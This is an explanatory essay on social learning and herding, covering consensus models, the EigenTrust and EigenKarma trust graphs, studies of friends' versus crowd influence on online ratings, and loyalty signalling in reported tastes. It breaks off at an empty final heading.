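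### When a crowd that talks converges on the truth

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies a simple model of how people can change their minds repeatedly as they discuss a question with friends. The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the model in 1974. Everyone starts with an independent estimate. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of their neighbours' latest estimates, which may include their own. They don't try to work out who got which information from whom.

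Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same estimate, which is a weighted average of the initial ones. Golub and Jackson call each person's weight in that average their influence. People are influential if influential people trust them. As the population grows, the shared estimate converges on the truth if and only if the largest single influence shrinks to zero.

If all connections are mutual and everyone gives equal weight to each person they listen to, a person's influence is proportional to their number of connections. Suppose that 1,000 fans each listen to themselves and to one celebrity, who listens to herself and all of them. The celebrity has 1,001 connections and each fan has two, so her influence is 1,001 / 3,001, or about a third. About a third of her initial error remains in what everyone believes, however many more fans join.

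If s<sub>i</sub> is the influence of person i and the initial errors are independent, the effective number of opinions in the final estimate is 1 / Σs<sub>i</sub>². For the celebrity and her 1,000 fans, this is about nine. If the same 1,001 people sat in a circle and listened only to themselves and the person on either side, they would all have equal influence, and the number would be 1,001. So a crowd can be accurate even if people hear only from friends, but it can be inaccurate if many people's friends all rely on the same person.

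Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Degree-Weighted Social Learning*, found that giving more weight to well-connected neighbours makes the crowd less accurate. This is relevant to websites that give popular users' votes extra weight. Under homophily, opinions may converge quickly within a group of similar people but spread slowly between groups, according to the overview *Networks* (2016).

### When seeing more people makes things worse

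When people repeatedly average their opinions, everyone has time to hear from everyone else, but when they each choose once, in order, early choosers have more influence because more people can observe them. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), Dasaratha and He study how much this matters when people herd naively, mistaking copied choices for independent evidence.

In this model, a person counts an early signal once for each path it can take to reach them. When the diners announced their exact beliefs in turn, Dan counted Ann's signal four times because it reached him directly, through Bob, through Carol, and through Bob and then Carol. If each diner had heard only the previous one, Dan would have counted every signal once and reached the correct conclusion. Dasaratha and He prove that adding links makes naive people more likely to become convinced of something false.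 So does bringing two separate groups into closer contact. Groups that stay partly separate combine more independent evidence, but they can disagree forever.

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested whether people guess more accurately when they can see more of other people's guesses. The 1,040 participants, in groups of 40, guessed in turn which of two possibilities was true. Each had a private signal that was enough on its own to be right 69 percent of the time. Participants had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75 percent chance in dense ones. The last eight people in each group were right about 78 percent of the time in sparse networks and 73 percent in dense ones. Rational people at the end of a dense network would have been right at least 97 percent of the time.

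In a second version, the first 32 people guessed without seeing anyone else's guess, so their guesses were independent. The last eight were right 68 percent of the time if they saw about eight of these guesses and 72.5 percent if they saw about 24. More observations helped once they no longer overlapped, but participants made poor use of them. If the early guesses were about as accurate as the signals allowed, participants who followed the majority of 24 would have been right more than 95 percent of the time.

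Even rational people can learn less when their friends observe each other. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2020), in *Learning Dynamics in Social Networks*, describe people who see which of their friends have bought a new product, such as an electric car, and then decide whether to test it. Suppose Iris can observe John and Kate. She learns less if John can also observe Kate. When Kate has bought the car, Iris already knows it is good, so John's purchase adds nothing. When Kate hasn't bought it, John becomes more pessimistic and is less likely to try it, so Iris has less chance to learn from him. For the same number of friends, a person is therefore better off if the friends do not observe each other. Real friends often form close circles, so they rarely meet this condition.

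### Following trusted people at scale

Nobody has enough friends to judge every seller, post or file on the internet. A trust graph, which records who trusts whom, can extend a person's trust to their friends' friends and beyond.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an early method for scoring trust in networks where people download files directly from each other's computers and some deliberately share fake or damaged files. Each member i scores every other member j by subtracting bad downloads from good ones, with negative totals set to zero. Dividing by the sum of i's scores gives c<sub>ij</sub>, the share of i's trust that goes to j. This prevents a member from gaining influence by handing out enormous scores. However, a member with a bad record looks the same as an unknown one, since both have a share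 of zero.

To judge a stranger, a member can ask the people they trust and give more weight to those they trust more. They can then ask those people's contacts, and so on. EigenTrust repeats the following step until the scores stop changing:

t<sub>j</sub> = (1 − a) Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>ij</sub> t<sub>i</sub> + a p<sub>j</sub>

Here t<sub>j</sub> is j's trust score. In each round, members pass on a fraction 1 − a of their trust to the people they trust. The remaining fraction, a, goes back to a starting group, which p describes. In EigenTrust, this group is a few members already known to be reliable, such as the network's founders. Each member ends up with a single global score, much like the influence in Golub and Jackson's model.

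EigenKarma applies a similar idea to online communities, but gives each reader their own scores. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development built the prototype. When a user upvotes someone, that person joins the user's trust graph, and some of the user's trust passes to the people that person has upvoted. There is no public total, and each reader sees only the karma from people in their own graph.

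### Trust scores for four people

The EigenTrust formula produces personal scores if the starting group consists of the reader alone. Suppose that four members of a forum have upvoted each other as follows:

- Ann gave three quarters of her upvotes to Bob and one quarter to Carol.
- Bob divided his equally between Ann and Carol.
- Carol divided hers equally between Bob and Dan.
- Dan gave all of his to Carol.

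With a = 0.2, the scores that Ann sees satisfy these equations:

Ann = 0.2 + 0.8 × ½ Bob

Bob = 0.8 × (¾ Ann + ½ Carol)

Carol = 0.8 × (¼ Ann + ½ Bob + Dan)

Dan = 0.8 × ½ Carol

The first column of the table gives the solution, rounded to whole percentages. The other columns change the reader or the value of a.

| Score of | Ann reads, a = 0.2 | Dan reads, a = 0.2 | Ann reads, a = 0.05 | Anyone reads, a = 0 |
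|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 32% | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| Bob | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Carol | 27% | 37% | 34% | 37% |
| Dan | 11% | 35% | 16% | 19% |

If a post's karma is the sum of its voters' scores, an upvote from Bob is worth 30 points to Ann and 20 to Dan. Ann has never upvoted Dan, but she also gives him some weight because Carol has upvoted him.

### Is there no global score to game?

A common argument for personal trust graphs is that they have no global score for manipulators to inflate. Suppose Eve joins the forum and creates 1,000 fake accounts to upvote her posts. An ordinary vote total would rise by 1,000. But nobody Ann trusts, even indirectly, has upvoted Eve or her accounts, so Eve's score in Ann's graph is still zero, and the argument is correct for this attack.

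Eve can gain more of Ann's trust by winning over one real person. Suppose Dan likes one of her posts and now splits his upvotes equally between her and Carol, while Eve and her fake accounts upvote only each other. With a = 0.2, Eve and her fake accounts together receive 16 percent of Ann's trust, and Eve alone receives 9 percent, slightly more than Dan. The trust they receive keeps circulating among them instead of passing to anyone else. With a = 0.5, they receive only about 2 percent, but Ann's scores then depend much more on the few people she upvotes herself.

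Kamvar and colleagues considered a version of this attack in which some members share only good files and use the reputation they earn to promote others who share bad ones. A personal graph may help an attacker choose whom to win over. In the EigenKarma prototype, someone who opens a new account and upvotes one person sees roughly whom that person trusts.

The scores may also be more global than the argument suggests. Every reader in the example gets the same scores if a is zero, and nearly the same scores if a is small. At a = 0.05, Ann's graph ranks Carol above Bob, even though Ann gave Bob three times as many upvotes, because the rest of the forum favours Carol. A forum that uses its core team's trust graph to decide what everyone sees has a global score whatever the value of a, and an attacker only has to win the team's trust.

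Following trust scores can also produce lock-in without an attacker. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest members who always downloaded from the most trusted member who had the file. That member gained trust with every download and was on the way to supplying almost everyone. A different member came out on top in each run, much as different songs succeeded in different Music Lab worlds. Choosing members at random, in proportion to their trust, largely solved the problem. Kamvar and colleagues also reserved a 10 percent chance for members with no trust, since newcomers could otherwise never earn any.

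### Does a trust graph repeat its owner's errors?

A trust graph starts from its owner's judgements, so it can spread the owner's mistakes as well as their preferences. Whether this is a problem depends on what the scores are for. If Ann loves noodles and upvotes other noodle lovers, her graph will lead her to restaurants she enjoys. But if she wrongly believes a food supplement cures colds and upvotes people who agree, her graph will give more weight to others who share the belief, and each post she sees and upvotes as a result will strengthen the effect. She may take their agreement as confirmation, although she is shown their posts because they agree with her.

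Even without such a mistake, a personal graph can rest on few opinions. Leaving out Ann's own score, 44 percent of her trust at a = 0.2 goes to Bob, 40 percent to Carol and 16 percent to Dan. Their weighted average is worth 2.6 independent opinions if their errors are independent, but only 1.4 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A larger graph would help, but if it mostly adds people who agree with Ann, the limit of 1/r still applies.

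Supporters of EigenKarma reply that people with good judgement will cut their ties to unreliable groups, which then lose influence over everyone else. This may protect careful users, but it does little for those inside an unreliable group, because the group scores as trustworthy in their own graphs. It also depends on users recognising bad judgement, which is easier when the result is a damaged file that fails when opened than when it is a mistaken argument that readers find convincing.

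Mixing in outside opinions would reduce the problem. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that members could combine the global score with their own experience:

personal score = d × global score + (1 − d) × own trust

With d = 0, members rely only on people they have dealt with, and with d = 1 they all follow the same ranking. Intermediate values let a member avoid someone who treated them badly but treats everyone else well, while still drawing on what others know. Ann could get a similar benefit by reserving part of her starting trust for people outside her circle, or by using a system that rewards posts approved by groups that usually disagree. How much weight outsiders should get depends on the subject. For restaurants, their different tastes may hurt the recommendations she gets more than their independence helps, but for the supplement she has much more to gain from people who don't share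 her beliefs.

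## What people do with friends' and strangers' ratings

Someone rating a film sees an average from strangers and perhaps a few ratings from friends, then chooses a number without working out how many independent opinions those ratings represent. *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* (Lee, Hosanagar and Tan, 2015) examines how the two sources affect that number on Flixster, a social network for film fans. Each film's page showed the average rating from all users and, separately, each friend's rating and any review they had written.

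The published version of *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* reports that users moved toward the crowd's ratings for some films and away from them for others, depending on the film's popularity, but always moved toward their friends' ratings. Users were less likely to follow the crowd when they had friends on the site. They also gave higher ratings when more friends could see those ratings.

Users who rate against the crowd are also influenced by it. A user who gives a film a four because everyone else has overpraised it might have given it a six if the page had shown no earlier ratings. The finding about friends agrees with the model in *Social Learning in Networks of Friends versus Strangers*, where cascades are more likely among friends. But Flixster's users normally rate films after watching them, so the study measures herding in general rather than cascades.

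### The figures in an earlier draft

A freely available earlier draft of the paper gives detailed figures, which may not match the published ones. It also differs in emphasis, reporting that users generally follow the crowd, with no reversal for some films, and that friends' ratings have a smaller effect.

The draft covers 17 popular films from 2007, with about 30,600 ratings by 20,473 users on a scale from 1 to 10. For 22 percent of the ratings, at least one friend had already rated the film. For these ratings, the estimated coefficient is 0.77 for the crowd's average and 0.29 for the friends' average. When an average is one point higher, the odds that the user gives a higher rather than a lower rating are e<sup>b</sup> times as large, where b is the coefficient for that average.

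The crowd's averages run only from 7.0 to 9.2, because each combines many ratings of a popular film, while the friends' averages cover the whole scale. A one-point difference is therefore much more unusual for the crowd than for a few friends, so comparing the effects of one-point differences doesn't show that the crowd matters more than twice as much as friends.

| | Crowd's average | Friends' average |
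|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Change in odds for one point | × 2.2 | × 1.3 |
| Range in the data | 7.0 to 9.2 | 1 to 10 |
| Change in odds from lowest to highest | × 5.3 | × 13.5 |

Extreme values are rare, so typical differences also matter, and by that measure the crowd's and friends' ratings have roughly equal effects. The average ratings of the 17 films have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while individual ratings have one of about 2.1. If friends' ratings vary as much as anyone else's, a typical difference in the crowd's average multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and a typical difference in one friend's rating multiplies them by about 1.8. The average of three friends' ratings varies less, and if those ratings are independent, a typical difference in it multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

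The draft's evidence that friends reduce the crowd's influence is also weaker than it first appears. The crowd's coefficient is 1.07 across all ratings and 0.77 where a friend had already rated the film, but the second estimate comes from a model that also includes friends' ratings. Those ratings are correlated with the crowd's, so including them shifts some of the crowd's estimated effect to friends. The draft also estimates that the crowd's coefficient drops by only 0.001 with each additional friend who has rated the film. Even for the user with the most such friends, 114, the total drop would be only about 0.1.

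### A larger audience

The draft's estimates for audience size are larger. Doubling a user's number of friends on Flixster raises the odds of a higher rating by about 7 percent across all ratings, and by about 21 percent where a friend had already rated the film. This influence differs from copying because it depends on who will read the rating rather than on what anyone has said. A user might want to please those readers, for example.

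But people who love films may both give high ratings and make many friends on a film website. The draft partly allows for this by giving each user their own baseline generosity, and the estimates barely change. However, this method assumes that generosity is unrelated to how many friends a user has, which is what is in doubt. Following the same users as they gained friends would be a better test.

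Even small shifts in ratings could matter commercially. Lee and colleagues estimate in the draft that, across 269 films from 2007, a half-point increase in a film's average rating goes with about 10 percent higher box-office takings the following weekend. Conversations outside the website could have raised both ratings and takings, so the ratings may not have caused the whole increase.

### When quality, taste or visibility looks like influence

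A film's new ratings can be strongly related to its earlier average even if raters don't influence each other. In the draft's Flixster data, the musical *Hairspray* averaged 8.8 and *Fantastic Four* averaged 7.0. Even if nobody ever looked at another person's rating, the next person to rate *Hairspray* would probably give it more points than the next person to rate *Fantastic Four*, because audiences liked it more.

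Lee and colleagues take account of critics' ratings, advertising and box-office takings, but these are poor measures of how much audiences enjoy a film. The correlation between critics' and users' average ratings was only 0.22. For instance, critics gave the action film *300* an average of 5.1, while users gave it 8.5.

The draft corrects for this by subtracting the previous user's rating of the same film from each rating, which cancels out anything that makes a film better for everyone. A user's rating is then 0.41 points higher when the crowd's average is one point higher, compared with 0.27 points for the same difference in the friends' average. This makes the crowd's estimate about 1.5 times the friends' estimate, down from 2.7 times before the correction. The crowd's estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant.

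Another version of the model assumes that earlier ratings affect a user's rating only by changing how good the user thinks the film was. Before correcting for quality, the friends' effect is about twice the crowd's for each of the 17 films. The same data can therefore show a larger effect for either friends or the crowd.

Subtracting the previous user's rating does not remove the effect of tastes that only friends share. If two friends' tastes give their ratings of the same film a correlation of 0.27, then when one friend rates it one point higher, the other will rate it 0.27 points higher on average, which is as large as the draft's whole estimate for friends. Some of that estimate probably reflects influence, but the data cannot show how much.

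Wang, Zhang and Hann (2018), in *Socially Nudged*, used the timing of friendships to separate influence from homophily in online book ratings. Homophily should make future friends' ratings similar even before they connect, because they already have similar tastes. Influence through the site's friendship features can begin only afterwards. Friends' ratings were significantly more similar after the friendship formed. This is better evidence of influence than similarity alone, although two people might also connect just as their interests are converging, for example when both take up crime novels.

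On many websites, a friend's activity also determines what a user sees. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (Kozitsin and Proskurnikov, 2026) examined likes on 308 local news posts among about 290,000 users of the Russian social network VKontakte. Users were more likely to like a post if friends of their friends had liked it, even when none of their own friends had. Influence may have passed along the network, these users may have had similar tastes, or the site may have shown them the post because it was popular in their part of the network. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they could not see what appeared in users' feeds.

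They also found that users were more likely to like a post when the friends who had already liked it belonged to several unconnected circles. People may treat such friends as more independent of each other, but more circles may also provide more routes for a post to reach the feed. Once the analysis accounted for these circles and for friends' friends, users with more friends who had liked a post were less likely to like it themselves.

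Randomised experiments can separate friends' influence from the similarity between friends. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Confirmed* (2015) describes one by Ravi Bapna and Akhmed Umyarov on purchases of an online service. People were about 60 percent more likely to buy the service if their friends had bought it. Friends' choices can therefore have a large effect, though part of it may come from people learning that the service exists.

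### Taste products and experienced raters

Whether the crowd or friends have more influence may depend on the circumstances. *Multidimensional Observational Learning in Social Networks* reports two experiments on how other people's purchases affect buyers. Buyers learned more from strangers when products differed mainly in quality than when the differences were mainly a matter of taste. The effect of friends' purchases did not depend on the type of product.

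This is sensible, since strangers may not share the buyer's taste. For products that differed as a matter of taste, closer friends also had more influence. The amount of contact between two people mattered more than how they were connected in the network.

In *Three Essays on Social Learning*, Jae Young Lee (2014) examined why people turn to others with similar tastes. Friends who share tastes also tend to be easier to reach, so Lee ran an experiment that varied similarity separately from ease of access. Before deciding whether to buy a product, participants could ask their contacts about it. They preferred similar contacts mainly because they expected more useful information from them, rather than because they were easier to ask.

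Participants also responded to whether their contacts resembled each other. Suppose Ann shares tastes with both Bob and Carol, but Bob and Carol have different tastes. Lee found that people in such mixed groups recognised that they could learn more, which fits the theory that less correlated sources are more valuable. They found it harder to seek information there, so they asked fewer questions, but they still bought more often.

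As people gain experience, they appear to follow strangers' ratings less and friends' ratings more. *What Drives Herding Behavior in Online Ratings* (Sunder, Kim and Yorkston, 2019) analysed about two million observations from a community of 44,108 board gamers over ten years. The crowd influenced the average rater more than friends did, but as raters gained experience, the crowd's influence weakened and that of friends grew. When the two disagreed, experienced raters sided more with their friends.

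An experienced player may know which friends are good judges of a complicated strategy game. But players may also replace their early friends on the site with people who like the same games, which would make friends' ratings look more influential over time. Sunder and colleagues used statistical methods to isolate influence, but they did not assign friends or experience at random, so the study gives better evidence that the pattern exists than of what causes it.

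Its result for the average rater is compatible with the published Flixster study, although that study found that friends' ratings led to imitation more consistently. The crowd could have a stronger average effect, even if it sometimes pushes raters away from its opinion, while friends have a weaker effect that always goes in the same direction.

### Influence toward unfamiliar things

In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) looked for social influence that takes people beyond their existing tastes. Influence within those tastes is hard to distinguish from shared taste, and it matters less. They used data on more than a million Spotify users, including public playlists and records of who followed whom.

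The researchers estimated each user's musical tastes from the artists the user listened to. They then used statistical matching, which compares people who are alike in measurable ways, to estimate how peers' choices affected whether a user took up a new artist. Peers with similar tastes were more influential, while peers with less similar tastes introduced users to more unfamiliar artists.

Peers whose tastes partly overlap with a listener's can broaden that listener's taste the most, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a fraction s of a peer's music is already within the listener's taste, and that the listener accepts the same fraction of the rest. The share of the peer's music that is both unfamiliar and accepted is then s(1 − s), which is 25 percent when the overlap is 50 percent, but 9 percent when it is either 10 or 90 percent.

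Arvidsson and colleagues also simulated whole networks. When peers' tastes partly overlapped, artists could succeed even if their success wasn't predictable from listeners' initial tastes. This didn't happen in networks that connected only people with identical tastes or only people with dissimilar tastes. However, the simulations rely on estimates of influence that could be too high if two users share a taste that their listening history doesn't reveal.

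A randomised experiment on the Chinese platform WeChat avoids this difficulty. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, divided more than 2.1 million users into three groups for two weeks. One group received articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two received articles that their contacts had shared, but only one of them could see the contacts' endorsements. Those two groups got their articles in the same way, so shared taste cannot explain a difference between them.

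Users generally preferred familiar subjects. The odds that they clicked on an article were about half as large if they had not clicked on its main topic in the previous month. Showing the endorsements raised the measure of unfamiliar topics in the articles they chose by 0.7 percent. Algorithmic selection raised it by 2.8 percent compared with contacts' articles without endorsements. Contacts had shared more unfamiliar material than the algorithm selected, but users were less inclined to open it.

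The WeChat result confirms that a visible endorsement can lead people toward unfamiliar content, but the effect there was small. It may be larger for music, where a listener can try a song in seconds and replay it for years. Clicking on an article also takes less commitment than adding an artist to a playlist.

### Being influenced and being misled

Few of these studies can show whether influence made anyone's judgement worse. If Bob gives *Hairspray* an eight instead of a six after seeing a friend's rating, there is no correct rating to compare his with. To measure error, researchers need to know what would have been best for the person.

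Zhang and Godes (2018), in *Learning from Online Social Ties*, studied how ties between users affected the quality of their decisions in an online community. They counted a tie as strong if two users followed each other, and as weak if a user followed someone who didn't follow back. Additional strong ties improved decisions immediately. Additional weak ties made decisions worse at first, but improved them once users had enough experience, eventually by more than strong ties did. Zhang and Godes suggest that newcomers have to learn a community's norms before they can make good use of its opinions.

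The board gamers relied more on friends as they gained experience. If they were like the users in Zhang and Godes's study, they may have been turning away from more distant sources just as they became able to benefit from them. But the comparison is loose, because the distant sources in that study were people the users had chosen to follow, not anonymous members of a crowd.

*Beyond the Stars* measures accuracy more directly, because its participants earned money for choosing well. The 2,279 participants could pay to take one of two quizzes about celebrities, with a reward for each correct answer, or choose a free task with a fixed payment. In one market, the quizzes differed in quality because one was easier for everyone. In the other market, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50, so the better choice depended on the participant, much as it does with taste.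 The quizzes were called "Blue" and "Yellow" so the names didn't reveal these differences.

In the markets with ratings, participants arrived one after another in groups of 30 and saw the average rating of each quiz. In the quality market, 32 percent of buyers who saw no ratings chose the easier quiz, compared with 73 percent of buyers in the second half of each group with ratings. Average earnings across all participants in that half were 14 percent higher than without ratings. In the market where the best quiz depended on age, ratings had no significant effect on earnings.

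Participants chose the higher-rated quiz about equally often in both markets, but following the ratings helped only where raters and readers needed the same thing. The buyers in *Multidimensional Observational Learning in Social Networks* relied less on strangers when tastes differed, but the quiz-takers had no way of knowing that they should do the same.

Average earnings can stay the same while many individuals do worse. In the market that depended on age, later participants were more likely to choose the quiz for the young if more of the early participants had been young. An early lead for that quiz helps younger participants and costs older ones money. However, there were only 14 groups, and the relationship was statistically significant only in the analysis of individual choices, not of whole groups.

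Showing ratings separately for each age group solved much of the problem. Participants in the second half of these groups earned 13 percent more than those who saw only the overall average. The raters who helped them were strangers of a similar age, so people can benefit from the ratings of others with similar tastes without knowing them.

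## Taste reports as signs of loyalty to a group

A loyalty signal is a taste or opinion that someone reports partly to show that they belong to a group. It can mislead others even if the speaker knows exactly what they like. People may have a reason to misstate their taste in music to friends, unlike people who earn money for picking the better quiz. Similarly, Flixster users gave higher ratings when more friends could see them.

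### Four meanings of "I love it"

Beethoven's *Great Fugue* is a dissonant piece for string quartet that many listeners find hard to enjoy at first. In a post on LessWrong, Goetz (2011), in *Things you are supposed to like*, describes being bored and irritated by it, yet feeling strong pressure to like it because doing so marks a person as a connoisseur. Someone who says "I love the *Great Fugue*" may be in one or more of these situations:

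- They enjoy listening to it.
- They say that they enjoy it, whether or not they do.
- They have come to enjoy it because people in their circle do.
- They believe it is a great work, whether or not they enjoy it.

Goetz expects he would come to like the piece after enough earnest listening, whether it is great art or "pretentious garbage". If so, the likelihood ratio of his liking it is about 1:1, and he would learn as little about the music from liking it as Carol learned about the food from Bob's dinner at restaurant A.

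A professional music scholar who replied to the post finds the piece "remarkable but not at all pleasant" and agrees that some of its admirers may be showing off. But people like what is familiar, and they can't fully separate their own pleasure from what others have told them. If a best friend recommends a novel, a reader gives it more patience and may end up enjoying it only for that reason. The scholar considers that enjoyment no less genuine. Loving most of Beethoven's other music is also a reason for patience, because it is evidence that the fault may lie with the listener.

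The scholar is right that the pleasure is real, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to play the piece again, but Goetz is also right that it may be poor evidence for anybody else. A stranger who reads the review is outside the circle that helped produce the pleasure, and may only be bored. In *Enjoying musical fashion*, another LessWrong post, alexflint accepts both points about a new Radiohead album. The writer loves it, puts this down partly to the band's status among "the cool kids", and expects to fail a blind test against imitations.

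Familiarity does not, however, make people like everything. Goetz hates "My Sharona", which a housemate played constantly. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) discusses an earlier study by James Cutting, in which students saw lesser-known Impressionist paintings four times as often as famous ones and came to prefer them. Meskin and his colleagues tried this with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, whom critics deride. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, viewers liked Millais more after repeated exposure and Kinkade less. With only two painters, the study can't show that exposure generally makes people like good art more and bad art less. But if it often does, coming to like the *Great Fugue* would be some evidence in its favour after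 all.

In *Debunking Taste*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also distinguishes people who fake a taste from people whose sincere taste has a social origin. Telling opera lovers that they love opera because of their class is unlikely to stop them loving it. Nguyen suggests that such explanations are better at undermining people's dismissals. A snob may despise dance-pop after hearing very little of it, so a group's hatreds are probably less reliable than its enthusiasms.

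### A model of a loyal report

A simple formula shows what loyalty does to ratings. Let t be a person's true taste, g the rating that the group expects (its "line"), and k the weight the person puts on loyalty. They report

(t + kg) / (1 + k)

A person would report this number if they wanted to minimize the squared distance from their true taste plus k times the squared distance from the group's line. With k = 0 they report their true taste, and with k = 1 they report the midpoint between the two.

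Suppose that the members of a music club would privately give the *Great Fugue* 4 out of 10 on average, that the club's line is 9, and that k is 1. The average report is then (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5, which is 2.5 points too high. If true tastes have a standard deviation of 2 points, reports have one of only 1 point, because loyalty pulls everyone toward the same number. Asking more members reduces the random error but leaves the bias as it was:

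| Members asked | Typical random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 2.5 points |

Loyalty also makes the club members' ratings agree more closely, so a reader who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy will be more confident in these biased ratings than in honest ones.

Someone who knows both g and k can undo the bias by solving for t:

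t = (1 + k) × report − kg

Here this gives 2 × 6.5 − 9 = 4. A reader who wrongly assumes k is 0.5 gets 5.25, which is still closer to the truth than the reported 6.5. One way to estimate k is to compare reports before and after the club changes its line. If the line falls from 9 to 5 and the average report falls from 6.5 to 4.5, reports have moved half as far as the line, so k is 1. But this works only if true tastes stay the same. If members have also started to enjoy the piece less because their friends do, the estimate of k is too high. Anonymous ratings are a more direct check, since they remove most of the reward for loyalty.

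Strong loyalty can destroy the information about members' tastes. With k = 9, a member whose true taste is 5 would report 8.6, and one whose true taste is 10 would report 9.1. On a site that accepts only whole numbers, both would give a 9, and no correction can recover the difference.

Loyalty can also change which piece ranks first. Suppose club members privately rate another quartet 6, but the club's line on it is 5. With k = 1, they report 5.5 for that quartet and 6.5 for the *Great Fugue*, although they enjoy the other quartet more. Outside ratings help if the outsiders have no line or an opposing one, which is why some scoring rules discount agreement within a group.

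### The pleasure of agreeing with friends

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people enjoy this kind of loyalty too much. In a passage quoted in *The Evil Pleasure* (Wei, 2008), he describes the deep pleasure of sharing with friends a belief that most people reject, and the still deeper pleasure of letting everyone know. He calls the feeling evil because it poisons people's judgement. He says evidence may sometimes force people to disagree with the majority, but tells them to "take no pleasure when you and your associates disagree with others".

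Hanson adds that friends may have seen the same evidence. If so, their agreement is less informative than it feels, as it is whenever friends' errors are correlated.

Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), replied that social pressure can fight bias as well as encourage it. His lunch group at George Mason University has a norm of "bet or change your mind", and its members think less of anyone who breaks it. This is a good answer to the claim that group loyalty always harms judgement, but the effect of loyalty depends on what the group rewards. Caplan's friends show loyalty by being willing to test any belief. In a group that expects members to reach a particular conclusion, the same wish for approval pulls them away from the evidence.

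Hanson observes that the pleasure depends on most people disagreeing. One likely reason is that a belief everyone holds can't show who belongs to the group.

### Dropping a taste when outsiders adopt it

In *Where Consumers Diverge From Others*, Berger and Heath (2007) tested whether people avoid popular options for this reason. They asked 201 Americans to choose among three unnamed options in each of 19 categories, from music to dish soap. Participants knew only that 65 percent of other people had chosen option A, 25 percent option B and 10 percent option C. In categories that people use to judge each other, such as music and hairstyles, 31 percent chose option C, compared with 16 percent in the other categories.

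To rule out the possibility that these participants simply expected to dislike popular music, Berger and Heath asked 40 students to name their favourites among familiar brands and artists. Two or three weeks later, the students helped to tally answers that they thought came from other people. The researchers had made up these answers so that six to eight out of ten agreed with the student. The students then chose again, expecting to discuss their choices with others. In the categories that people use to judge each other, they dropped an average of 1.11 of their earlier favourites, compared with 0.72 in a control group that had tallied nothing. The students already knew what they liked, so the tally seems unlikely to have taught them anything about quality.

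A further experiment separated copying a group from showing membership of it. Participants named a group and learned how 100 people had chosen:

| Option | Chosen by | Of whom group members | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| B | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| C | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Someone who wanted to learn from the group would choose A, its most common choice. Someone who wanted to be recognised as a member would choose C, since nine in ten people who choose it belong to the group. When people belonged to the group and the category was one that people use to judge each other, 39 percent chose C and 30 percent chose A.

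In *Who Drives Divergence?* (2008), Berger and Heath report a field study with yellow wristbands that raised money for a cancer charity. Research assistants sold them to 38 students in one Stanford dormitory and 38 in another across campus. A week later they sold 36 more in the dormitory next door to the first, an academically minded one whose residents were known as "geeks". Over the following week, the number of students wearing the band fell by 32 percent in the dormitory next to the geeks and by 6 percent in the one across campus, although boredom should have affected both equally.

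The evidence is weaker than this contrast suggests. The comparison rests on 36 students, involved a single pair of neighbouring dormitories and only just reached statistical significance. As Berger and Heath acknowledge, students may also have dropped the band because they saw more people wearing it, regardless of who those people were.

Their experiment with junk food is a better test of signalling. Some of the 76 undergraduates read that graduate students ate the most junk food on campus. In an apparently unrelated study, they all then picked snacks to take home. When other participants could see them choose, those who had read about graduate students took less junk food than the rest. When they chose alone, the reading made no significant difference. It had apparently changed what they were willing to be seen choosing, not what they liked. A common complaint about theories that trace taste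 to status, made by Dynomight in *Taste games*, is that they are hard to falsify, since their supporters can say that anyone who denies playing for status is playing at a higher level. This experiment could have counted against signalling by finding no difference between public and private choices.

Whether people abandon a taste depends on who else adopts it and what kind of taste it is. Stanford students said they would give up a hairstyle once 54 percent of business executives had copied it, but would wait until about 71 percent of Princeton students had. They said they would keep their dish soap even if every executive used it. The students were guessing at their own behaviour, which people may be poor at predicting.

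### How loyalty breaks a herd

With loyalty, later adopters can drive earlier ones away, whereas in the basic cascade model they make no difference because everyone knows that they are copying. A fan whose true taste for a band is 6, whose friends' line is 9 and whose k is 1 reports 7.5. If the friends' line drops to 3 because the fan's parents start to like the band, the fan reports 4.5. The rating falls suddenly although neither the music nor the fan's enjoyment of it has changed.

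A herd that breaks up in this way does not necessarily become wiser. The friends all leave together for the next band, so their departure is no better evidence about the music than their arrival was. Insiders can delay the breakup by choosing signals that outsiders fail to notice. *Subtle Signals* finds that people with expert knowledge of a product category prefer discreet markers that others "in the know" can recognise, especially when they consume the product in public.

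A wish to be different can even strengthen a cascade. In the model in *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019), people want to make the right choice but incur a penalty that grows with the share of earlier people who chose the same thing. In the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carol, signals are right 70 percent of the time. Without the penalty, Bob tosses a coin when his signal contradicts Ann's, so two adoptions in a row favour adopting by about 3:1. With a small penalty, Bob breaks the tie by going against Ann. If he adopts after she does, Carol knows that his own signal favoured adopting, and the two adoptions now favour it by 0.49:0.09, or more than 5:1. Carol has a stronger reason to follow them and is less likely to be following a mistake.

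### Herding within a group

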